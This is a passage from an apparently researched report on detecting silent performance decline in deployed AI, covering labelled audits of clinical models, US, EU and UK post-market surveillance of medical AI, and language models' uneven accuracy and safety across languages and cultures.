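| Flagged | 11,400 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 154 | 10.4 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,600 | 360 | 1,900 | 80 | 4.5 |
| Low score | 80,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 1 | 40 |

Multiplying the number of ill patients found in each group by the number of patients each one represents recovers the counts of 1,600, 360 and 40 ill patients, and so the sensitivity of 0.8. The margin of error is still about five percentage points, but the audit needs 5,000 labels instead of 12,300. Most of this reduction comes from separating the borderline patients from those with low scores. An auditor who knew only which patients the model had flagged would still need about 11,800 labels, because the 400 missed cases would be scattered among 88,600 unflagged patients.

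The last row is the weak point because the audit will find one ill patient there on average but could easily find none or three, which would move the estimate to 0.82 or 0.77, respectively. The design also works best while the scores still rank patients well. If a shortcut had given low scores to half of the missed patients, the estimate would still be right on average, but its margin of error would grow to nearly eight points. The auditor therefore needs to keep sampling the low-score group, even if that seems wasteful.

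Auditing PPV takes much less labelling, since it involves only flagged patients. In this example PPV is 0.14, and 186 labelled flags would measure it to within five percentage points. A hospital that reviews only its alerts can learn how many are false, but nothing about the patients the model missed.

### Subgroups

An acceptable average can hide a group for whom the model fails. If 10% of ill patients belong to a group in which sensitivity is 0.5, and sensitivity is 0.83 for everyone else, overall sensitivity is about 0.8. An audit with 246 ill patients would include about 25 from the small group, enough to estimate their sensitivity only to within 20 points. Estimating it to within five points requires 385 ill patients from that group. At 2% prevalence, that means labelling about 19,250 randomly chosen members of the group, more patients than in the audit of the whole hospital.

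The formula for n does not include population size, so a small group needs as many labelled cases as a large one with the same sensitivity. Testing many groups also adds false alarms, just as running many tests does in an input monitor.

Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that a monitor can get more from limited data by checking whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any of several groups, rather than tracking PPV in each. This was the most sensitive of the three kinds of monitor they compared. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because a model that was slightly miscalibrated from the start can also set it off. It also helps only if someone has chosen the right groups in advance, or at least groups that overlap with the affected patients.

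### An audit in India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, by Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), reports an audit of this kind in everyday use. Google's retinal software, here called ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 photographs at random from all uses of the software. The published results cover 4,537 patients from 45 sites run by ARDA's largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals, between January 2019 and July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

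Of the photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade, 146 showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to lead to blindness. ARDA's sensitivity for these stages was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but the programme also refers moderate cases, so every patient with severe disease got a referral. In a broader category that includes diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% of patients with the disease got no referral.

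The sensitivity estimate is precise even with only 146 cases because percentages close to 100% vary less by chance. It probably leaves out about a dozen patients whose photographs ARDA rejected as ungradable, since four misses in 146 would give 97.3%, not the published 97.0%. The team also dropped photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree. These were probably harder to grade, and the software may have done worse on them.

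The audit is good evidence that ARDA worked well on average over four and a half years, but weak evidence about any one site or period, because the 146 severe cases amount to about eight a quarter and three a site. If sensitivity had dropped to 80% for one quarter, that quarter's sample would have had about a one-in-six chance of containing no missed cases.

The result also does not carry over to other software and other ways of taking photographs. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a house-to-house study across 20 regions of India, in which field workers with little training used handheld cameras. The software was a different product, developed on photographs that clinical experts had taken through dilated pupils. It identified 63% of the eyes with disease that needed a referral.

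### Prediction-powered inference

A hospital that can afford only a few hundred labels can combine them with a cheap proxy for the rest of its patients. The proxy might be a second model's answer. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the labels to correct the proxy's errors:

estimate = average proxy over all cases + average of (label − proxy) over the labelled cases.

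Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its model is wrong on 10,000 X-rays. Its answers differ from a second model's on 12% of them. Radiologists then label a random 400. The deployed model is wrong on 15% of these according to the radiologists' labels, but on 11% according to the second model's answers. Relying on the second model therefore understates the error rate by four percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12% + 4% = 16%.

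The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the proxy is, so the proxy's quality affects only the precision. The 400 labels alone would give a margin of about 3.5 points. If the second model is mistaken in 6% of cases about whether the deployed model is wrong, the combined estimate has a margin of about 2.5 points, which would take roughly 800 labels without a proxy. A poor proxy can make the margin wider than the labels alone would give, so later versions multiply the proxy by a factor η in both averages. Setting η to 0 ignores the proxy, and the hospital can choose η from earlier data.

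All this depends on the 400 being a random sample of the 10,000. If doctors choose which X-rays to label, the correction describes only the cases they chose. Ulichney and Coston note that the basic method does not handle covariate shift or labels that are missing because of earlier decisions.

### Testing labels as they arrive

Labels usually trickle in, and a hospital will want to look at them more than once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows any number of looks without pushing up the false-alarm rate. It raises an alarm when

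L_t > U_0 + ε.

Here U_0 is an upper confidence limit on the model's error rate in the source population, L_t is a lower confidence limit on its error rate since deployment, after t labels, and ε is the increase that users will tolerate. L_t comes from a confidence sequence, which Amoukou and colleagues later used in their label-free monitor. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the permitted false-alarm rate.

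Suppose the model erred on 10% of 1,000 labelled source cases. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a source sample of that size added about 2.5 percentage points to the upper limit on the source error rate, which here would make it about 12.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm sounds once the hospital is confident that the error rate exceeds 17.5%, so a rise to 16% would probably never trigger it.

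The guarantee requires no assumption about whether the shift is in the inputs, the prevalence or p(y|x). The test also raises no alarm for harmless changes. On photographs of everyday objects with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm, because only that degraded performance enough. Labels can arrive late or in batches, but late labels delay the alarm.

The test tracks the average error since deployment, so a long record of good performance delays the alarm when performance later worsens. If a model errs on 10% of cases for a year and then on 20%, the average takes another year to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and responding to the first that raises an alarm. This approach reacts faster, but it replaces the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm with a minimum average time between false alarms.

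*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added prediction-powered inference to this test. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, for which a larger network supplied the proxy. As the images became noisier, the model's average error rose above the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm.

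The proxy therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth, from 200 labels to 160. The gain was smaller in a second experiment, on a small language model answering exam questions. The error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the proxy and 530 without it. Better proxies gave earlier alarms. When the weakest of five language models supplied the proxy answers, the alarm came at step 509 on average, compared with step 450 for the strongest. The team allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower allowance would lengthen these delays.

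### Spending a label budget

A hospital that only has to choose between two models needs fewer labels than one that has to measure either model's accuracy. Cases on which both models give the same answer cannot affect the choice, so the hospital can label only the cases on which they differ. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for image classifiers. It directs labels to disagreements that could still change which candidate is ahead, and stops when the labels left in its budget could not change the leader or when the possible gain is too small to justify more labeling. On one set of distorted images, it reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while a method that used a fixed number of labels per batch needed 7,065 to reach 79.2%.

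Extra labels can do harm when the labelled cases are a biased sample. Suppose a new model is two points more accurate than the old one across a hospital, but three points less accurate in the one clinic that supplies the labels. A small sample from that clinic might favour either model by chance, but a large one will almost certainly favour the old model and make the hospital confident in the wrong choice.

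### Deciding when and where to audit

Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator can work for every kind of shift without labels. Methods that assume a particular kind of shift can do well, but checking that assumption requires labels. The sequential tests do not need such an assumption, because their false-alarm guarantee comes from the labels. The evidence therefore supports treating labelled audits as the only general way to establish how well a model performs, and any estimate made without labels as provisional.

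In practice, nobody can audit everything. If three specialists had to grade each of 12,300 patients, one estimate of sensitivity at one hospital would take 36,900 readings. A small random audit is feasible, but as the figures from India show, it could miss a faulty camera at a single clinic. A count of rejected photographs might reveal that fault within days. Someone has to decide which hospital, month and patients the specialists should review, and signals that need no labels are often the only evidence available for that decision.

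Based on this, Dolin and colleagues propose first testing for a change in the data, then testing performance if the data has changed, and then finding the affected subgroup and collecting more labels from it. But a concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so their test for it requires labels at the first step.

A hospital can cover that case by labelling a small random sample all the time and adding labels wherever an alarm sounds. It must then record each patient's chance of selection. If it normally labels one patient in 100 but labels one in ten at a clinic with an alarm, each labelled patient from that clinic should count ten times and each of the others 100 times. Without those weights, the extra labels from a clinic where the model is failing would make its performance across the hospital look worse than it is.

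## Post-market surveillance of medical AI

Post-market surveillance is the collection of evidence on a product's safety and performance after it goes on sale. Whether it can detect silent degradation depends on the kind of evidence collected. American device law regulates the company that sells the software, and much of the regulator's post-market evidence comes from that company and from people who report problems. The law does not require a hospital to keep labelling a random sample of its patients.

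### Four checks and what each can detect

| Check | What it compares | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The maker's test results with a standard or an earlier product | Poor performance on the maker's own test cases | Poor performance at hospitals unlike the test sites |
| Local validation | The model's answers with labels from one hospital | Poor performance there, even from the first day | Any decline after the test |
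| Continuous monitoring | Recent inputs, outputs or labelled results with earlier ones | A change over time | Performance that was poor from the start; without labels, concept shift |
| Incident reporting | One event with what a user expected | Visible faults, such as a crash or an impossible measurement | Plausible wrong answers |

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require prospective testing on people, as the American Hospital Association notes in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA acknowledges in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that tests on old records and fixed benchmarks can give a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

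Local validation fills part of the gap, but many hospitals skip it. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital information technology, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch.

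Recurring local validation would retest the model on local data at fixed intervals and after any event that could affect it, such as a new scanner or a software upgrade like the one that tripled an AI tool's recall rate in Scotland. It can detect both poor performance at the outset and a later decline, provided the decline lasts until the next test, but the hospital has to pay for labels each time.

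### Why incident reports miss silent failure

The FDA's main database of device problems is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. A hospital that finds its AI tool missing more cancers than before therefore need not report this unless it concludes that the tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

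Some of a medical AI model's errors may become apparent from what later happens to the patient. A cancer the model missed may turn up a year later, and a patient it failed to flag may develop sepsis the same night. This weakens the argument against relying on error reports, which is that plausible wrong answers look like right ones, so the errors behind silent degradation go unnoticed and seldom reach the database.

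A missed case leads to a report only if doctors discover the illness, check the model's output, and file a report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ill patients a year and its model's sensitivity is 0.8, so the model misses 200. If doctors later discover the illness in half of these patients, check the model's output for a fifth of those, and report a tenth of the cases they check, the hospital files 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 reports a year. If sensitivity falls to 0.6, the model misses 400 patients and the hospital files about four reports. Even with sensitivity still at 0.8, chance alone would produce four or more reports in about one year in seven, so nobody could infer from the reports that the number of missed patients had doubled.

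A doctor also has good reason not to report a single miss, because a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses one ill patient in five even when it is working as intended. Degradation is a change in that rate, which cannot be calculated from a database of individual reports because the database does not record how many patients the model assessed.

### What US reports and recalls show

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those of other devices cleared by the same route. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer, since software that analyses an image cannot break inside a patient, or that their failures are harder to see.

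A later study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which the AHA summarises, covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by a delay or loss of function.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, because people clearly do discover some wrong outputs, but it does not show how many they miss. A recall also generally needs a defect that the maker can find and correct. A model that works as designed but does badly on one hospital's patients may have no such defect, even if its errors there are just as harmful.

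About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall, so this figure is only weak evidence that most problems are present from the start rather than developing slowly.

Researchers who study adverse event databases doubt that they capture problems specific to AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines MAUDE for this reason. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review covering three jurisdictions, cites concerns that many adverse events stay hidden and adds that details of the reported events are often not public.

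A survey by ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, gives a sense of how much hospitals know about AI errors. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

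The large number of unsure respondents is consistent with the argument, since it is their job to know. But the sample is small, and the tools they encountered most often were ambient scribes, which write up a consultation from a recording. A doctor can check such a note against what the patient said an hour earlier, whereas checking an X-ray that a model has marked as normal requires a second reading.

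A database of reports cannot show whether reporting is enough to catch failures, because people don't report failures they haven't noticed. The documented failures of sepsis and pneumonia models are better evidence that reporting is not enough, since researchers found them by collecting labels. These cases are also a skewed sample, because a failure that a hospital noticed and quietly fixed would be less likely to appear in a research paper.

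### How much evidence exists

Surveillance after clearance would matter less if the evidence before it were strong. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
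| Evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small, uniform patient groups or excluded vulnerable patients. Lunde blames these weaknesses on financial incentives, the cost and difficulty of multi-centre trials, and a clearance process based on similarity to earlier products.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found publications for 39.4% of devices, a much higher figure than Lunde's. The figures differ probably because Lunde searched from registered trials, while most published studies of these devices use old records. Lunde may also have missed trials whose registration does not name the product. Even so, thousands of hospitals are using devices whose effect on patients nobody has measured in a trial.

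Such trials would supply the trustworthy baseline that a monitor needs to detect a decline, but they would not show whether a model still works at a hospital that took no part in them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that many of the FDA's public summaries lack basic facts about the maker's study, including its design, its timing and who the patients were. A hospital relying on such a summary cannot tell how much its own patients differ from the source population.

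Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before clinicians detect a decline in performance.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than this finding, because a research paper may not describe what a hospital did later, and 12 projects are a small sample of hospital AI projects.

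### The United States in December 2026

The FDA's request for comment, published in September 2025, was an attempt to find out what hospitals and makers already do. FDA asked six groups of questions:

- which measures of safety and performance people use, and over what period
- which tools they monitor with, and how they divide the work between experts and software
- where their data come from and how they deal with gaps
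- what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond to a decline
- how users' behaviour changes a device's performance
- what barriers and incentives they have met, and how they protect privacy

The request for public comment mainly sought information on methods already in use at scale in clinics. It proposed no rules, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

The request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, and gives detecting changes in inputs and outputs as an example of a strategy. The distinction between these terms matters for any rule that follows, because a requirement to monitor only inputs and outputs would not cover pure concept shift.

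New guidance has come slowly. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even when final, FDA guidance is a nonbinding recommendation.

The predetermined change control plan is one part of the system that is already final. In such a plan, a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on certain changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* calls this the most significant innovation in the FDA's approach to AI. These plans speed up the repair of a degraded model, but someone must first detect the degradation.

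The FDA is considering generative AI, which produces text or images, separately. In an August discussion paper on the technology, the agency also asked about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In September the agency awarded a $1.29 million contract to test, using a million examinations, whether a panel of language models can grade AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If this works, grading would be much cheaper. But several language models can share the same error, so their agreement would still need to be checked against radiologists' judgments.

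The most direct step towards national surveillance is a contract between the FDA and ECRI. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, described it at a conference on November 18, 2026, and ECRI (2026) announced it formally on December 3. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data on devices in use, and that ECRI will publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028 if the 12 months start after that.

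A programme of this kind could compare hospitals and expose a model that has performed badly at one of them from the first day, which that hospital's own monitor would miss. The comparison works only if the hospitals define and count errors in the same way. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at managing AI than those that don't, which would make national performance look better than it is.

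ECRI also now accepts reports of errors involving AI through its network for reporting device problems, which dates from 1972. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI has begun to receive such reports. ECRI investigates each one and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. This is useful for visible faults, but the network, like MAUDE, depends on people noticing them.

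Radiology has gone further than most specialties in monitoring deployed AI. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry checks AI results against radiologists' reports and lets each facility compare its figures with those of others. The reports serve as proxy labels, so a change in how radiologists write them could look like a change in the model.

In December 2026 the college also launched an accreditation programme, described in Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Facilities will need an inventory of the AI they use, a local acceptance test, continuous performance monitoring, staff training and security. The programme also covers some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. It will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. The local test and continuous monitoring together come close to recurring local validation, but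 the programme will reach only facilities that seek accreditation.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law puts a more explicit duty on makers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires them to collect data on a device's performance actively and systematically throughout its life. Their surveillance plans must include indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. They must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could upset that balance.

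These rules are better suited to detecting silent degradation than a system based only on injuries. The regulation's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, so a fall in sensitivity can count before anyone has linked it to a particular injury. Makers must also report trends in incident rates, which individual reports cannot show. But a maker can calculate a trend only from incidents it knows about, and the regulation does not require testing on labelled data at each hospital that buys the product.

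The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would also require makers of high-risk AI to monitor its performance throughout its life, and organisations that use it to watch how it operates and tell the maker about risks. Most AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device counts as high-risk.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed changing the device rules so that most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly to medical devices. As of December 2026, the binding monitoring duties for makers of medical AI are therefore those in the Medical Device Regulation.

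Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan for each device, report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), usually within 15 days, and look for trends. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to recommend a new framework for AI in health care. In October 2026, British and American regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

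Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States are all moving some of their oversight from approval to real-world use. One form of this is conditional authorisation, in which a product goes into use while its maker gathers more evidence. For example, Yesil reports that recent draft guidance for Britain's National Health Service would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. A trial period creates a reason to collect labels and sets a deadline for reviewing them.

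### Who should monitor, and who should pay

Makers have the strongest claim, legally and technically, to the job of monitoring deployed medical AI. They are responsible for the product, they can change it, and they may see the same model at work in hundreds of hospitals. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, says in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) that the FDA's ordinary oversight already covers devices after sale. The telehealth group ATA Action also wants makers to be accountable for generative AI, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

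However, a manufacturer usually lacks the diagnoses, because they are in hospital records. It also has a conflict of interest, since finding a decline means disclosing a fault in its own product. The early figures for Epic's sepsis model show that a company's test results can differ from those of others even when no one has acted in bad faith.

Hospitals have the records to test a model on their own patients, but a lack of money and expertise makes this difficult. A small hospital needs as many labelled cases as a large one and may take years to see enough patients.

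The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health-care organisations, wrote to the FDA in 2025. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it wants oversight to concentrate on higher-risk devices and wants the FDA to address the lack of resources, especially at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Concentrating on high-risk devices would leave fewer cases to label. But a device's risk class reflects how much harm an error can do, and a hospital unlike the training sites may have far more errors than others using the same device.

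A shared registry would spread the cost of monitoring. The Paragon Health Institute, an American policy group, proposes one in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), because some AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that testing before sale may not reveal. Under its proposal, makers would periodically retest their devices on existing test data, and health systems would pool performance data in registries that flag bad trends.

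The first mechanism, retesting a model on the same old cases, requires few resources but does little to detect problems in a new setting. A model that has not changed will give the same answers to those cases, whatever is happening at the hospitals that use it. Retesting detects changes in the software, which matters for models that keep updating themselves, but only the registry would detect changes in the patients.

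A registry can also hide that change if it publishes only pooled results. Suppose 20 hospitals each contribute 12 ill patients, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 at 19 hospitals and 0.4 at the other. The pooled sensitivity is 0.78, which looks normal. If the registry publishes each hospital's results separately, the model has about a two-in-three chance of correctly flagging five or fewer of the 12 patients at the hospital with the lower sensitivity. That result would stand out, because it would occur only about once in 250 times at a hospital with a sensitivity of 0.8. A fall to 0.7 at one hospital would usually stay hidden either way.

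Makers and hospitals have started pooling evidence without waiting for regulators. In August 2026, twelve American health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, which sells medical imaging AI, to share evidence and lessons on governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Such an arrangement brings together the maker's software and the hospitals' diagnoses, but it is less independent than a registry in which the maker has no role.

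Harvey argues that surveillance will help patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds it. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, warns that rules covering a product's whole life raise barriers to entry and concentrate the market, since a large company can spread the cost of a monitoring team over many products. Moving the cost to hospitals would protect small makers at the expense of small hospitals. Public money for a shared registry would avoid some of these problems, but Schabacker gave no figure for the FDA's contract with ECRI, so it is hard to judge how much monitoring the contract will pay for.

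Hospitals are therefore best placed to supply labels, a registry to compare hospitals, and makers to fix the model. But a registry may detect a decline months before the maker has a remedy, and during those months only the hospital can protect its patients. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker urged hospitals to settle before launch who has the authority to take a device offline. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to switch it on again.

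### Clinics that rely on foreign clearance

FDA clearance often enables worldwide sales, and Lunde warns that poorly tested tools then reach low- and middle-income countries without local validation or safeguards. The FDA assesses a device for its intended patients in the United States, so clearance is not evidence that the device works in a clinic where patients arrive with more advanced disease, the scanner is 15 years old and tuberculosis is common.

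Post-clearance surveillance transfers just as poorly to new settings. The ECRI programme will collect data from American hospitals, so its dashboards may show that a device is stable in Ohio while it fails in a district hospital in Malawi. Makers that sell a device in the United States must also tell the FDA about serious harm it causes abroad, but only if they hear of it. A clinic with no radiologist may have nobody to recognise the device's errors, in which case no report will reach the maker.

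Such clinics therefore depend most on local validation but are often least able to afford it. Two programmes described earlier suggest ways to address this. The World Health Organization's toolkit for tuberculosis software makes local data part of adopting the product. Google's audit of its retinal software in Tamil Nadu used labels from specialists abroad, but it relied on a wealthy maker and a large local partner, which a clinic buying software from a small foreign company may not have.

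A health ministry could make similar audits a condition of purchase, with the maker paying for the labels and local specialists choosing the cases. The product's price would then include the cost of the audits, which the ministry could compare with the cost of doing without. A clinic buying on its own could start more cheaply by following Schabacker's advice to American hospitals and asking who else uses the device, whether their patients and staffing are comparable, and whether anyone independent has tested it there. If nobody has, the clinic would learn more from a few hundred labelled local cases than from the device's clearance.

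## What worse performance means across languages and cultures

A clinic can test an imported X-ray tool on a few hundred local cases because the tool does one job. A general-purpose language model answers almost any question in almost any language, so no single set of labelled cases covers its use. When it serves a new language community, it can get worse at understanding requests, answering correctly, behaving safely, or fitting its answers to local facts, law and custom, and it can fail at one of these while doing well at the other three.

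### Four kinds of failure

In early 2025, nine members of an international network of government AI institutes gave two open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same prompts in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a French prompt containing an instruction not to discuss space travel, followed by a cipher to decode. The cipher hid a question about the first crewed moon landing, but the model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world. Its response counted as acceptable because it avoided space travel, even though the model had misunderstood the hidden text.

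A model can do worse in some languages even on questions whose answers are the same everywhere. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes a test of 103 everyday questions about objects, space and time, translated into 131 language varieties. The best model got at least 90% right in 125 of them, but 37% in Idoma, a Nigerian language. Guessing would get 25%.

Safety behaviour can fail in an answer that is clear and mostly sensible. When the institutes asked what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised the user to avoid direct contact and report the activity to the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but advised talking to the neighbour.

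An answer can also be right in one country and dangerous in another. In Haiti, chloroquine still cures the deadliest form of malaria, but in most of Africa the parasite is resistant to it. A model that recommends chloroquine to a patient in Kenya could cause a death, even though the same advice would be correct in Haiti. If the user doesn't mention a country, the same question has a different right answer in each place, so moving the model from Haiti to Kenya is a concept shift.

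Law varies in the same way. One of the institutes' prompts meant to tempt a model into infringing copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user there is lawful. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035.

A single score can mix these failures. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Some requests were harmless but had a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent failed if it posted the password, but also if it could not use the tools. The team recorded comprehensibility and invented content separately, which helps to distinguish a dangerous agent from a confused one.

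### When people in one culture disagree

In South Korea, many families bow to their ancestors at a memorial rite called *jesa*, while many Protestants regard the bow as idolatry and hold a prayer service instead. If a user asks what to do at a grandfather's memorial, "bow twice" is the right answer for a family that practices *jesa* but offensive to one that considers it idolatry. Both families are Korean, so even local experts can't give the answer a single correct label.

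Suppose 60% of people in a community prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. If a majority vote decides the correct label, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%, even though it fails 40% of users. If an update makes the model always give the other answer, its score drops to zero, but the share of users who get the answer they prefer falls only from 60% to 40%.

Reviewers disagree about safety too. Vij and colleagues report significant disagreements among four Korean reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw a response again. The Korean team proposed replacing the yes-or-no label with several grades. That would help with borderline cases, but someone would still have to decide whose grade counts. Recording the spread of reviewers' answers would keep the disagreement visible.

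It can also be unclear which community's standards should determine the label. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The annotator also had to follow guidelines written for the whole exercise. Under these guidelines, a response that gave details that would help someone make a fake news video of a public figure was acceptable if it included a warning. The annotator found this questionable.

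### Why fluent text hides the failure

Some failures are so obvious that nobody would act on the answer. When one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father, it produced barely comprehensible text about a film star, then switched to English and wrote about the actress Reese Witherspoon.

The Farsi advice about the neighbour was readable and polite, as is a recommendation of chloroquine. Readers often take good grammar as a sign of competence, but a model can write a language well without knowing much about the places where people speak it. One of the two models mostly answered Farsi prompts with direct translations of its English answers. Such a model can bring facts and assumptions from English-speaking countries into its Farsi answers with no change in style that would alert the reader.

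Users are badly placed to notice these errors because they ask about things they don't know. The developer's staff may not read the language, and the model that the institutes used as an automatic judge marked the problematic Farsi answers as acceptable. As models improve, they will probably stop producing gibberish before they stop getting local facts wrong, because they can learn grammar from ordinary text in a language, but that text may contain little about local malaria treatment. The remaining failures would then be harder to notice.

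### The gaps in 2026

*Global PIQA* provides good evidence that the gaps have narrowed. Its 2026 version tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and many open-weight models, all from early 2026 or before. Some of the closed models averaged over 90% across all languages, both on translated questions and on questions that native speakers wrote. An older test, *S-Eval* (2024), found that models were less safe in languages with less available text, although the three closed models in its main comparison were fairly consistent.

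The averages hide much lower scores in some languages. On the translated questions, even the best closed model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open-weight model tested, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. The second gap matters to a hospital or ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers, because it can't choose a closed one.

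The table gives the best score any model achieved in six African languages. The translated questions have four options and the local ones have two, so random guessing scores 25% on average on the translated set and 50% on the local set. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among n options for the rest, its average score is k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives the "known" columns.

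| Language | Translated: score | Translated: known | Local: score | Local: known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |

Models can evidently read the questions in Lingala and Malagasy, but they are far less accurate about daily life in the places the local questions describe. Raw scores drop by about 20 points, and correcting for guessing roughly doubles the drop.

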